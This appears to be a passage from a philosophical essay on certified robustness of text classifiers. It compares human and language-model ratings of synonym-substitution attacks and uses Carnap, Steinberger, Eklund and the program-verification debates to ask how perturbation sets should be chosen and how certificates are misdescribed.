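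The workers often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most common answer, compared with about 3.8 if all ten had picked among the five answers at random. Some of the disagreement was only between "agree" and "strongly agree". The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether two texts were similar, because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

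They then looked for a rule that readers would accept and chose a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute. With this limit, a similar one for whole sentences and a grammar check, the average ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Ye and colleagues certify over substitutes with a similarity of 0.8 or more. Readers would probably reject some of these substitutes, although the two thresholds are comparable only if the word vectors are.

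*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest study, with 378 participants, nine attacks and over 3,000 short reviews. Participants first labelled single texts as positive or negative, without knowing whether a program had altered them. They gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so they disagreed with the dataset on about one unaltered review in nine. Later they compared altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived as "No", "Somehow", "Almost" or "Yes", scored 1 to 4. The average score was 2.11. They saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts.

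One of the nine attacks, FGA, is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' program. Dyrmishi and colleagues credit FGA to Jia and colleagues. Its scores are the study's closest evidence of how people would judge the texts in a certified set. People gave the expected label to 84.2% of its texts, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered texts, and rated its preservation of meaning at 2.67, the highest of the nine. However, FGA changes at most a fifth of the words, whereas the certificates allow every word to change.

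The more words an attack swaps, the more likely it is that at least one swap is unacceptable. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowd workers 100 single swaps from each of four attacks, with a few words of context. For the best attack, TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above "somewhat agree". If swaps were independent, a text with three of them would have a chance of 0.24³, or about 1.4%, of containing only acceptable ones. By this kind of calculation, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They argue that, although swaps are not independent, the estimate if anything understates this share.

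A fourth group of raters complicates the picture. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired three English teachers to rate 100 pairs of news titles for each of three attacks, and gave ChatGPT the same instructions. All three attacks also appear in the studies by Hauser and Dyrmishi, so the average scores for meaning can stand side by side:

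| Attack | Hauser and colleagues (1–7) | Dyrmishi and colleagues (1–4) | Teachers (1–5) | ChatGPT (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 2.09 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 1.85 | 1.7 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

BAE ranks last in the first two studies, but the teachers rank it first. The number of changes may partly explain this. In one news item that Chiang and Lee print elsewhere, TextFooler changes ten words and BAE two. Hauser's workers judged one swap at a time, so making fewer swaps did not improve BAE's rating, while the teachers compared whole titles. Dyrmishi's participants also saw whole texts, but these were reviews, where one new adjective can reverse the opinion. How well an attack preserves meaning apparently depends on the texts and on how people judge them, rather than being a single number that every study estimates with some error.

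### A dictionary and language models as judges

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), checked swaps without raters, by comparing them with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" only under another sense of "recommend". PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet but ignores the senses. Of the 26,600 words it replaced in 4,140 news items, 20.2% were replaced by a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% by a synonym in a wrong sense.

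Chiang and Lee also examined lists of nearest neighbours in the type of vector space that Jia and colleagues use, where antonyms lie far apart. On average, a list of 30 neighbours contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. WordNet records no relation between most of the other neighbours and the original word. The eight nearest words may include a higher proportion of synonyms than the first 30, and a word outside WordNet's list can still be a harmless substitute in a film review. But only this result of the group bears directly on how builders of certificates choose their words, and it gives little support to calling those words synonyms.

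Recent papers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT passed a basic check by giving two identical titles a perfect 5, but it rated all three attacks' output higher for preserved meaning than the teachers did. *LBA* (2026), which relies on a later model, GPT-4o, reports that the best of five attacks on film reviews scored 66.20% on its measure of preserved meaning. *TextCloak* (2026), which alters texts to stop others from training models on them, averages the ratings of three people and three language models, which hides any difference between the two groups.

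There is some reason to report that difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models' and people's judgements of whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and found no consistent connection between individual models' scores and human ratings. Judging harm is a different task from judging meaning, so this result only suggests that models' judgements of meaning may not match people's either.

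Where people still rate the altered texts, the results depend heavily on what they are asked. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports that at least 92% of its rewrites stay fluent and on topic, based on three people's ratings of 300 pairs. Their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, far above the 0.29 of Casadio and colleagues' annotators. But a rewrite can stay on topic and reverse the meaning, as when "The film was good" becomes "The film was not good". In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), evaluators were asked about meaning and judged that 7% of the altered texts had kept it, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. Some researchers use no human raters. *destroR* (2025), on attacks in Bangla, checks meaning only with a similarity threshold and lists the missing human study among its limitations.

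All these recent ratings concern altered texts that nobody has certified. The 290 pairs that Casadio and colleagues' annotators read are the only text pairs that come from constructing certified regions.

### Digits that people read differently

The clearest evidence from human judgements about a certificate comes from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a published model that reads handwritten digits. Its developers had proved that it labels 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

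One of the researchers edited 50 test images by hand, within that limit, to turn each digit into a different one. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 88% of the hand-edited images, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. The model's label matched people's on only 12% of these images. On 100 images altered by a program, the model kept the original label for 96% and matched people's label for 63%.

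Certificates cover 87% of the test images, so most of the hand-edited digits that the model misread were presumably inside certified regions. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof mathematically correct but say it does not make the model 87% accurate under attack, because people label many of the permitted images differently from the originals.

Training for robustness makes such errors more common. Among images altered by up to 0.3 that people relabelled, an ordinary network gave the same new label as people on 33%, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size did so on none. Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem because the test set contains no such images. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) report in *Balanced Adversarial Training* that training a text model to ignore small changes may similarly make it more likely to miss small changes that alter the correct label. Their experiments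 do not cover certificates.

A smaller limit would exclude the bad images but also many harmless ones, and the model could then fail on those. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple change of measure avoids this. Suppose a distance placed every review closer to all reviews with the same label than to any review with a different label. One positive and one negative review would then be enough to classify all others, since each new review would lie closer to the one that shares its label. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

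### A set unfit for its purpose or wrong about meaning

A realist about meaning holds that two sentences either mean the same or do not, whatever table anyone adopts. Tramèr and colleagues treat digits the same way, since their definitions assume a "labeling oracle" that gives each image its true label or rejects it as unreadable. They use people's answers to simulate this oracle. For the realist, the ratings show that a perturbation set was wrong, because its builder assumed that all its members share a label or a meaning, and some do not.

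On Carnap's view, the ratings are evidence of how well a set serves a purpose, since a set is not an assertion. A company that only wants its classifier to keep the right label could be fairly content with FGA's 84.2%, given that people assign the expected label to only 88.78% of untouched reviews. The same set and ratings could not satisfy a company that promises its customers that the permitted changes never affect meaning, because FGA scores 2.67 out of 4. Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. also say that the right constraints depend on the use, though neither group mentions Carnap.

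The realist can reply that the purpose makes little difference for the edited digits, since almost any reason for reading digits requires telling a 3 from a 5. A Carnapian can accept this and say that the set was unfit for almost every purpose. The two then agree about the model's errors but disagree about whether the set itself is false or the builder's assumption about it is.

Calling the permitted words "near neighbours" instead of "synonyms" removes the false statement but does not correct the model's errors. The objection that the set is unfit for its purpose still applies after the renaming, so it is more useful than the objection that the words are not synonyms, but making it requires first saying what the certificate is for.

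Realists also have to be careful about what low ratings refute, which is the statement that everything in the set means the same. Ye and colleagues make a different claim, that the prediction cannot be altered by "any possible synonymous word substitution". If their lists include a word that is not a synonym, this claim still holds, because the certificate covers the real synonyms as well. Only a synonym missing from the lists could make it false, and the rating studies cannot detect missing words because they cover only swaps that a program has made.

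### What disagreement among raters does to each reading

People were almost unanimous about the unaltered digits: 98 of 100 received the same label from every evaluator. When a program changed a small number of pixels by any amount, the evaluators reached no 70% majority on 18 of 100 images. (Tramèr and colleagues also count 55 images with a new label and 34 with the old one, which makes 107, so at least one of these figures is off.)

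A realist can treat such disagreement as error about a fact, which better raters and clearer questions should reduce. To some extent they may. But under the tighter limits that Morris and colleagues settled on, the largest group of agreeing raters grew only from an average of 5.09 out of ten to 5.6. Chiang and Lee's teachers, who assess writing for a living, split two to one on whether PWWS or TextFooler produced more natural titles.

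Some of the disagreement is also systematic. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers gave lower scores for preserved meaning than people with limited English. Adding more raters from the same mix of speakers would not remove that difference. The realist could reasonably side with the native speakers, but has no similar reason to side with two of the teachers against the third.

Alternatively, the realist can concede that the disputed cases have no correct answer, while holding that the clear cases do. It is clear without a vote, for example, that "a romantic ride" does not mean "a sappy motorbike". But a perturbation set has to include or exclude every sentence, so somebody has to decide the disputed cases. The researchers do this when they choose a minimum score. TextFooler's score of 3.28 fails if the minimum is 4 but would pass if it were 3. Quine expected facts and decisions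 to be mixed in this way.

Disagreement weakens the Carnapian reading less, because that reading does not require a single correct answer, but it makes averages a poor guide to whether a set is fit for use. If five raters answer 1 and five answer 5, the average is 3, just as it is when all ten answer 3. In the first case, half the raters think the meaning has been lost, and a company serving readers like these should expect many complaints, whereas in the second it might receive none. The company needs the distribution of answers, which averages such as *TextCloak*'s do not provide.

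It also becomes harder to meet Carnap's test for a genuine question, which is that both sides accept the same evidence as relevant. Two engineers who disagree about "decent" can agree to ask readers and still dispute the result. One might want native speakers and the other customers, or one might accept a bare majority and the other require nine in ten. They have to settle these points before they see the ratings. Otherwise, if ten readers split five to five, each engineer can choose the passing mark that supports the table they already preferred.

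## Whether the choice of a set can be reasoned about

An engineer who looks at the ratings first, and then picks the passing mark that keeps "decent" in the table, seems to be reasoning badly. Some readers of Carnap think his view leaves no room for saying so. If the rules for weighing evidence belong to a framework, nobody has any such rules to go by when choosing the framework itself. Thomas Ricketts wrote in 1982 that people choose a framework on "extrarational pragmatic grounds" and that "convenience lies in the eyes of the beholder", as Steinberger (2014) quotes him in *How tolerant can you be?*

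Carnap wrote that theoretical knowledge usually influences the choice of a framework. In *Opening the Door to Cloud-Cuckoo-Land*, George (2012) accepts that facts can incline people toward or against a framework, but reads Carnap as holding that this influence is not rational, because "rationality is a framework-internal notion". On this reading, for example, a definition of valid inference that matches scientists' intuitions may be expedient for certain purposes, but the match does not rationally warrant adopting it, and exploring a definition that conflicts with those intuitions would not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists George and Gürol Irzik among those who find a kind of irrationalism in Carnap.

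For certificates, the charge means that nobody could criticise a perturbation set. Low ratings for "decent" might lead a team to delete the word, as a good advertisement might, but would not give the team a reason to do so. When Casadio and colleagues call certificates over very small regions pragmatically useless, they would only be reporting a preference.

This dispute is partly about the word "rational". George agrees that one framework can be more useful than another for a given purpose, and quotes Carnap saying so. A critic who can show that a perturbation set does not serve its purpose may not care whether George would call the criticism rational. But George's reading of Carnap leaves unclear whether a company that ignores such a demonstration is making a mistake.

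### Separating the goal from the means

Steinberger argues that the choice of a framework can be criticised rationally. Suppose someone who only wants to arrive quickly chooses the longer of two routes. A friend may point out the mistake without calling the longer route "false". Someone who tries to build a physical theory in Carnap's Language I makes the same kind of mistake, because the language would make the theory weaker and more complicated for no benefit. Steinberger adds that if nobody could criticise such choices, researchers could agree on a framework only for sociological reasons.

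His solution is to split the question "Which form of language ought I to accept?" in two. The first part is what goal to pursue. Knowledge about the world cannot by itself tell people whether to go to law school, because that depends on whether they want, for example, a good income or to fight injustice in the courts. The second part is which means would best achieve the goal. This is a question of fact, such as whether a law degree raises incomes. In a reply to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, Carnap likewise called statements about means and ends "clearly factual", although he thought that value statements as such are neither true nor false.

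For Carnap, a factual question has to be internal to some framework. A selection framework, in Steinberger's term, contains the rules for judging which of several frameworks is fittest for a given goal. Steinberger treats the question of fitness as external to the frameworks being compared but internal to the selection framework, one level up. This makes it consistent with Carnap's view that the choice of a framework is an external question. For example, we can find out whether "decent" is in the first table by looking at the table. To judge which table is better for a company that wants favourable reviews to stay favourable, we need other rules, such as that nine out of ten readers must accept each swap.

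Steinberger finds it odd to attribute to Carnap the view that experienced people can judge which framework is best without any rules. He compares such judgment to chicken sexing, whose practitioners can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot explain how. Carnap, however, spent decades making frameworks exact so that people could work out the consequences of adopting them.

Carnap did say that the fitness of a framework is a matter of degree. Steinberger therefore suggests a score, which he adapts from Graham Priest's model of how scientists choose between theories:

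v(L) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

L is the framework, and each μ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well L does on one criterion, such as simplicity, relative to a fixed goal. Each w is the weight of one criterion, also between 0 and 1.

How useful a framework is also depends on what the world is like. A language for talking about lasting objects would be less useful if everything were in constant flux, as on the surface of the sun. Steinberger deals with this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, as decision theory does. Suppose a team can afford to certify its spam filter over misspellings or over synonyms, but not both. It values the misspelling set at 0.9 if spammers misspell words and at 0.2 if they use synonyms, and the synonym set at 0.3 and 0.7. If the team thinks that misspelling is 70% likely, the expected values are

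0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

and it should choose the misspelling set. Below a probability of about 45%, it should choose the synonyms. A colleague who thinks the team has misjudged the spammers can show it last month's spam.

### Scoring regions for medical queries

The experiment by Casadio and colleagues supplies real numbers for such a score. With the verifier ERAN and a classifier without special training, the small cubes around medical queries had a verifiability of 0.9786 and a generalisability of 0.0009. The boxes around rewritten queries had 0.5009 and 0.2874. If the two criteria have equal weights that sum to 1, the scores are

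small cubes: 0.5 × 0.9786 + 0.5 × 0.0009 = 0.490

fitted boxes: 0.5 × 0.5009 + 0.5 × 0.2874 = 0.394

so the cubes win, although they contain almost none of the new variants. The boxes win once the weight on verifiability falls below about 0.37. Other ways of combining the same four numbers also reverse the order:

| Scoring rule | Small cubes | Fitted boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 0.394 |
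| Weight of 0.3 on verifiability, 0.7 on generalisability | 0.294 | 0.351 |
| Equal weights, with generalisability as a share of the best result (0.3713) | 0.491 | 0.637 |
| The two numbers multiplied | 0.001 | 0.144 |

Steinberger remarks that the scale for the criteria is largely conventional, but the third row shows that the choice of scale can decide the outcome. The weights in that row are still equal, and the only change is that generalisability is measured against the 37.13% that the single trimmed box achieved. Giving two criteria "equal weight" therefore means little until both scales are fixed.

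Some comparisons don't depend on the scoring rule. The fitted boxes score higher than the large cubes on both measures, so they score higher under any rule that rewards both, whether it adds or multiplies them. An engineer who cared only about these two measures and still chose the large cubes would be objectively mistaken.

There is also a good argument against adding the two numbers at all. A region containing only the original query's vector is always certifiable, since one point gets one label, but it covers no rewordings (unless the encoder gives one of them exactly the same vector), so its verifiability is 1 and its generalisability is 0. A region large enough to contain every query has a generalisability of 1, but no verifier could certify it for a classifier that ever uses both labels, so its verifiability is 0. With equal weights, each of these useless regions scores 0.5, more than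 either the cubes or the boxes.

Whatever weights the company picks, one of the two useless regions scores higher than the fitted boxes. The boxes' two numbers add up to only 0.788, so their score is at most 0.788 times the larger weight, while one of the useless regions always scores the full larger weight.

Multiplying gives both useless regions a score of zero. This suits the company's goal better, because a guarantee helps a patient only if the query falls inside a region that the verifier has certified. If new variants fall into certified and uncertified boxes equally often, the product is the share of variants that come with a guarantee, about 14.4% for the fitted boxes and 0.09% for the small cubes. That assumption did not quite hold in the later experiment on robot questions, where the 15.92% of boxes that Marabou certified contained 19.00% of the new variants. A company with this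 goal would do better to count the guaranteed variants directly.

Better tools can also change the ranking. With the specially trained classifier and Marabou, the verifiability of the fitted boxes rises to 0.8224, and their score with equal weights rises to 0.555. With the same weights, the small cubes could score at most about 0.500, even if the verifier certified every one of them.

### The regress of selection frameworks

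The argument for multiplying relied on the goal of guaranteeing as many reworded queries as possible. Two engineers who agree only on "reliable guarantees for medical queries" might still disagree on whether to add or multiply. Each rule is a small selection framework, and someone has to choose between them.

This is a small instance of a regress that Steinberger raises against his own proposal. If Carnap's principle of tolerance applies to all frameworks, people are also free to choose their selection framework. To choose it rationally, they need another framework with rules for choosing selection frameworks, then another for choosing that one, without end.

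One way to stop the regress is to claim that a single selection framework is correct, namely standard decision theory. Its defenders point to representation theorems. Roughly, these show that if people's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe them as maximising expected utility. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Steinberger calls this position hard foundationalism and rejects it for several reasons:

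- People could use other rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Some theories of probability rest on non-classical logics, and each of them yields a different decision theory.
- Philosophers dispute whether representation theorems show that decision theory is correct.
- A selection framework also needs a logic, and Carnap left the choice of logic open.

He adds that it would not help to say that evolution or tacit convention gave us our selection framework, because the same explanation might then single out one logic as correct and eliminate tolerance. Hard foundationalism would not even settle the two engineers' dispute. Under decision theory, they should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about how to measure the utility of a set.

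Steinberger's own answer is "soft foundationalism". People start from the standards they already use, treat them as good enough for now, and revise them when they find better ones. They may occasionally have to go up a level to compare two selection frameworks, but they never have to make infinitely many choices at once. He compares this to Neurath's boat, Otto Neurath's image of knowledge as a ship that its sailors have to rebuild at sea.

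Steinberger admits that someone could start with rules for choosing frameworks so poor that no series of revisions would lead to successful science. He replies that Carnap took a fairly successful science for granted and asked how to improve its languages, and was not trying to explain how science got going.

Research on text certificates has less success to take for granted, and Casadio and colleagues write that its papers have not yet settled on a common methodology. No earlier paper on text had measured generalisability, so researchers who compared sets by the share they could certify were in effect judging them by verifiability alone. By that standard, no region scores better than a single point. Casadio and colleagues noticed this defect and added a measure of generalisability, without first having to find the one correct framework for selecting sets. Soft foundationalism predicts this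 kind of repair, though text certificates had been published for several years before anyone made it.

Steinberger calls the resulting notion of rationality "doubly relative" because it depends on both a goal and a selection framework. We can still use it to criticise the engineer who picked the passing mark after seeing the ratings. Carnap's tolerance allows any passing mark, but if the goal was to find out whether readers accept "decent", a mark chosen to guarantee a yes cannot serve that goal.

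### Eklund's reply

In *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality*, Eklund thinks that Carnap never had the problem Steinberger sets out to solve. For Eklund, frameworks are just languages, and choosing a language only settles what words mean. If we decide to use "leg" for tails as well, we can truly say "dogs have five legs", but no dog has gained a leg. In the same way, we can choose what to mean by "rational", but this doesn't affect what it is rational to do. People can therefore use the language they already speak to reason about which language to adopt.

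He sees another possible source for the puzzle. Carnap was a non-cognitivist about values, meaning he took value statements to express attitudes rather than beliefs that could be true or false. If there are no facts about norms, it may be natural to say that we impose them on ourselves, whatever frameworks turn out to be.

Eklund's reply is even more convincing for certificates than for logic, because a perturbation set is not a language. Two engineers comparing synonym tables share English, arithmetic and statistics. So even if Ricketts and George are right that Carnap put the choice of a logic beyond reason, the choice of a synonym table may still be open to reason. Steinberger's separation of goals from means is still useful, because engineers who argue about a table often do not say whether they are arguing about goals or means.

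Eklund thinks Carnap does face a different puzzle. Suppose there are objective facts about what is rational, and also about what is "schmational", a rival standard that sometimes recommends something else. Which should we follow? If we ask what we ought to do, the answer may be to follow reason, but someone could ask instead what we "schmought" to do, and the answer to that may be to follow "schmeason". Eklund leaves open whether such rival standards exist.

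Adding and multiplying are a harmless case of this. Both engineers accept that the small cubes win by the first rule (with equal weights) and the fitted boxes by the second. If each of them calls the winner under their own rule "better", the word will not help them decide, but they can still ask which rule measures progress towards the company's goal. Eklund's puzzle becomes serious only when people disagree about how to judge the goals themselves.

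### Goals that change with knowledge

So far the goal has stayed fixed while people looked for the best means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative to Steinberger's hierarchy that Howard Stein found in Carnap's later work. What people know affects what they value, what they value affects which frameworks they choose, and neither knowledge nor values has final authority. Carus (2017), in *Carnapian rationality*, develops Stein's idea in more detail and argues that tolerance can be part of a coherent conception of rationality. Steinberger himself gives a simple case, in which someone who wants a very high income learns that every profession that pays so well is too onerous or too dull, and may decide to settle for less.

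Something similar could happen to a company that wants its chatbot to recognise every question about whether it is a machine. The company learns that a verifier can certify only a minority of the boxes around rephrased questions. It might then seek guarantees only for misspelled and lightly reworded questions, and have a person check a sample of the rest. It also learns that annotators cannot agree on whether a question about the chatbot's favourite food counts, which shows that the original goal was never definite. The company therefore has to decide which questions call for disclosure. That decision changes the labels in its data, so the engineers have to retrain the classifier and repeat the measurements. The company could not have deduced its new goals from the measurements, but it did have reasons for adopting them.

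The same process lets a company lower its goal until it matches the certificate it already has. Carnap warned of a related fault in a 1929 lecture at the Bauhaus, which *Carnap's Scientific Humanism* (Damböck, 2024) discusses. He said that when people notice a conflict between their values, they often distort their beliefs about the facts instead of reconciling the values. A company that wants both a cheap certificate and a reputation for safety might persuade itself that patients rarely reword their questions. It could check that belief against its own records of what patients typed. If the company openly lowers its goal instead, it has no false belief to correct, but its customers can see how little it now promises.

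### Whether a purpose can be wrong

On Carnap's view, critics can object that a set is unfit for its stated purpose, that its fitness was measured badly, or that the scoring rule does not fit the purpose. But they cannot call the purpose false. Carnap thought it logically possible for two people to agree in all their beliefs, reason perfectly and still differ in their attitudes. Suppose one company wants its chatbot never to miss a question about its identity, and another accepts some misses to have fewer interruptions. They may agree on every measurement and choose different sets without either being mistaken about the world.

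Carnap nevertheless thought that reasoning could do a lot to change people's purposes. On Damböck's reading of Carnap, a rational person has to ask of any value what follows from it in practice and whether they want that, whether it is compatible with their other values, and whether it is their own settled attitude or the effect of a passing mood or propaganda. A company that promises to serve all patients equally well, but certifies its chatbot only for correctly spelled questions, fails the compatibility test if some patients cannot spell. In a fragment from 1958, first published in 2017, Carnap also required that the values of a perfectly rational person be "continuous and relatively smooth". By that standard, it would be odd to regard a set with 95% verifiability as excellent and one with 94.9% as worthless.

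Damböck includes cooperation among these requirements, by which he means looking for compromises that most opponents accept as fair. He thinks science and reason justify all of the requirements, because people who ignore them make decisions they later regret. This is plausible for consistency but less so for cooperation. A supplier might certify its model over tiny cubes because buyers are impressed by "98% verified" and do not ask what the cubes contain. The set serves the supplier's purpose well, and the supplier may never regret choosing it. If the supplier has led buyers to believe that the certificates cover ordinary rewordings, they can object that what it told them is false without having to call its purpose false.

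Other purposes involve no deception. Suppose a government uses a classifier to find and delete complaints about its officials. It publishes its perturbation set, which covers the misspellings that critics use to get past the filter. The same table could protect an email service from "fr33", and the certificates could do well on every measure in this section. Many people would say the government's purpose is wrong, and would mean more than that they dislike it.

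Carnap could oppose such a government and point out consequences of censorship that its defenders might not want. But on his view he would be expressing an attitude, which the officials could reject without making an error of fact or logic. Damböck reports that in 1938 the philosopher Joseph Alexander Leighton said in a speech that a logical positivist whom the Nazis put in a concentration camp could not rationally complain. Carnap was in the audience, and wrote in his diary that he had not slept well.

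Leighton's conclusion does not follow, because people can have reasons for a complaint without believing that the values behind it are true or false. They can appeal to other values that their opponents hold. But such an appeal gives no reason to someone who holds none of those values, and a moral realist will say that the officials are wrong even then.

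## Who chooses the set and who relies on it

A company that certifies its own spam filter chooses the perturbation set, relies on the certificate and hears the complaints when the filter fails. Often different people have these roles. If a developer sells a clinic a classifier that intercepts medical questions before they reach a chatbot, the developer chooses the set and the clinic relies on the certificate. When the classifier misses a question, a patient who has never seen the certificate may be harmed.

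Carnap left the people who work in a field free to choose their language. At the end of *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* he predicted that work in the field would sooner or later eliminate forms of expression with no useful function. This is plausible for physicists, because they have to calculate in the language they adopt, even if it is clumsy. The developer of the medical filter gets no such correction. If the perturbation set leaves out the way patients write, the proofs may even become easier, and the developer learns of the failures only if the clinic notices them and complains.

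### Whether tolerance makes users the judges

Under Carnap's principle of tolerance, nobody should prohibit the developer's set as incorrect. The principle does not require anyone to evaluate the set, and it does not specify whose purposes count. A developer could choose a set because it would look good in a publication and still satisfy the principle by stating the rule clearly. So even if the choice of a set is a practical matter that depends on purposes, it does not follow that users must judge the set by theirs.

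The argument needs a further premise about responsibility, for example that people who rely on a guarantee, or suffer when it fails, are entitled to have their purposes count in the choice of set. Most people would probably accept this premise, but it neither comes from Carnap nor depends on his view. Even a realist who thinks there is a fact about which sentences mean the same needs somebody to decide how much worse a missed question is than a false alarm. Carnap's view only rules out the developer's excuse that the set is simply the correct one and the clinic therefore has no say in it.

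Even with the premise, "the users must judge" is too strong. People leave many technical judgements to others, and a clinic can hire a consultant or wait for a regulator's approval. The clinic's own judgement also may not protect the patients, whose interests may differ from the clinic's. The premise supports only the claim that someone who answers to the people at risk must have the ability and information to judge the set.

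### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary software in the 1980s. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

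A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In Smith's example, a program splits a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. With 1 excluded, the program may return −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is still not what anyone wanted. Smith therefore proposes replacing "correctness" with "relative consistency", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

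He also asks whose intention a correct program should fulfil. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a wire. The medical filter has a similar chain. Patients want safe advice, so the clinic wants to catch medical questions. The developer turns this into robustness to rewording, an engineer turns that into a program that generates paraphrases, and the verifier receives sixty numbers that describe a box. The proof covers only the last step. Everyone may have done their job well, and the box may still have little to do with what patients type.

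Three years later a philosopher raised a different and much more controversial objection. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that deductive proof is appropriate for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argued that we can know what a physical machine will do only from experience, so a completely reliable method of guaranteeing it is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They said that nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that he had found the view he was attacking in published work by the computer scientist Tony Hoare and others.

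The logician Jon Barwise (1989) tried to settle the matter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accusing both sides of sometimes confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about a model apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it, whether the model is of planets or computers. He thought that models of computers fit unusually well. Models of a computer's surroundings and users are far harder to build, because they involve such things as what people believe about the program and want from it.

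In a certificate, Fetzer's gap between a function and a machine corresponds to the rounding errors that Murray measured, which are tiny for networks trained in the ordinary way. Smith's gap between the specification and the world corresponds to the mismatch between a perturbation set and what people write, where the failures are large. A clinic that can investigate only one of these should usually investigate the mismatch, unless it suspects the supplier of tampering with the network.

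The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), a post to an online discussion group, Fetzer accepted formal proof as one method among several for assessing software. He added that the obligation to avoid a mistake grows with the seriousness of its consequences, so a proof alone might be enough for a video game but not for radiation therapy. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against him, later said almost exactly what Smith had said. In a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing, she wrote that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models".

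Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is still scathing about Fetzer's 1988 article. He thinks its argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. He asked a colleague what remained to be tested in seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions have all been verified. The colleague's list included the assumptions behind the proof, the speed of the code, and whether the interface is what its designers intended. But Paulson does not think that testing could replace proof. A drive round the block lets a driver predict fairly well how a car will handle a hill, but a computer system can work well in tests and still fail under a very specific condition, like a car that drives beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

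### A chip sold as verified

A research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed the Viper microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. MacKenzie (1991) reports in *The fangs of the VIPER* that it was the first commercially available microprocessor whose design was claimed to have been proved correct, and that the resulting controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

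Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) how little the word "verified" conveyed. The designers had described Viper at several levels of detail. She proved that the second level agreed with the first, but both used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover whether Viper adds correctly. A third, more detailed description did cover arithmetic, but its comparison with the top level was unfinished. The manufacturers had already built the chips and were advertising them when she began that comparison.

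Cohn found errors in the designers' formal descriptions that the chips apparently did not have. She also made one herself, swapping the names of two lines while translating a diagram into logic, and deduced plausible results from the faulty version before she happened to notice. These errors were easy to repair. She was more concerned that a theorem's conditions, which the formal statement gives explicitly after an "if", can easily be dropped in advertising.

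Qualifying phrases can disappear from scholarly writing too. Barwise quoted Hoare as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Hoare had written "executing it in any given environment", and that Barwise had dropped the last four words. Barwise answered that earlier versions of his article had contained an ellipsis, which had somehow got lost. This happened in a mathematical society's journal, in an article about this problem, so we shouldn't expect a sales brochure to keep the phrase "for replacements in edition 3 of our table".

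### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure and that its language misleads people. They point out that a certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error. The two distances are the same only if the original label is right, which researchers know in an experiment but users generally do not.

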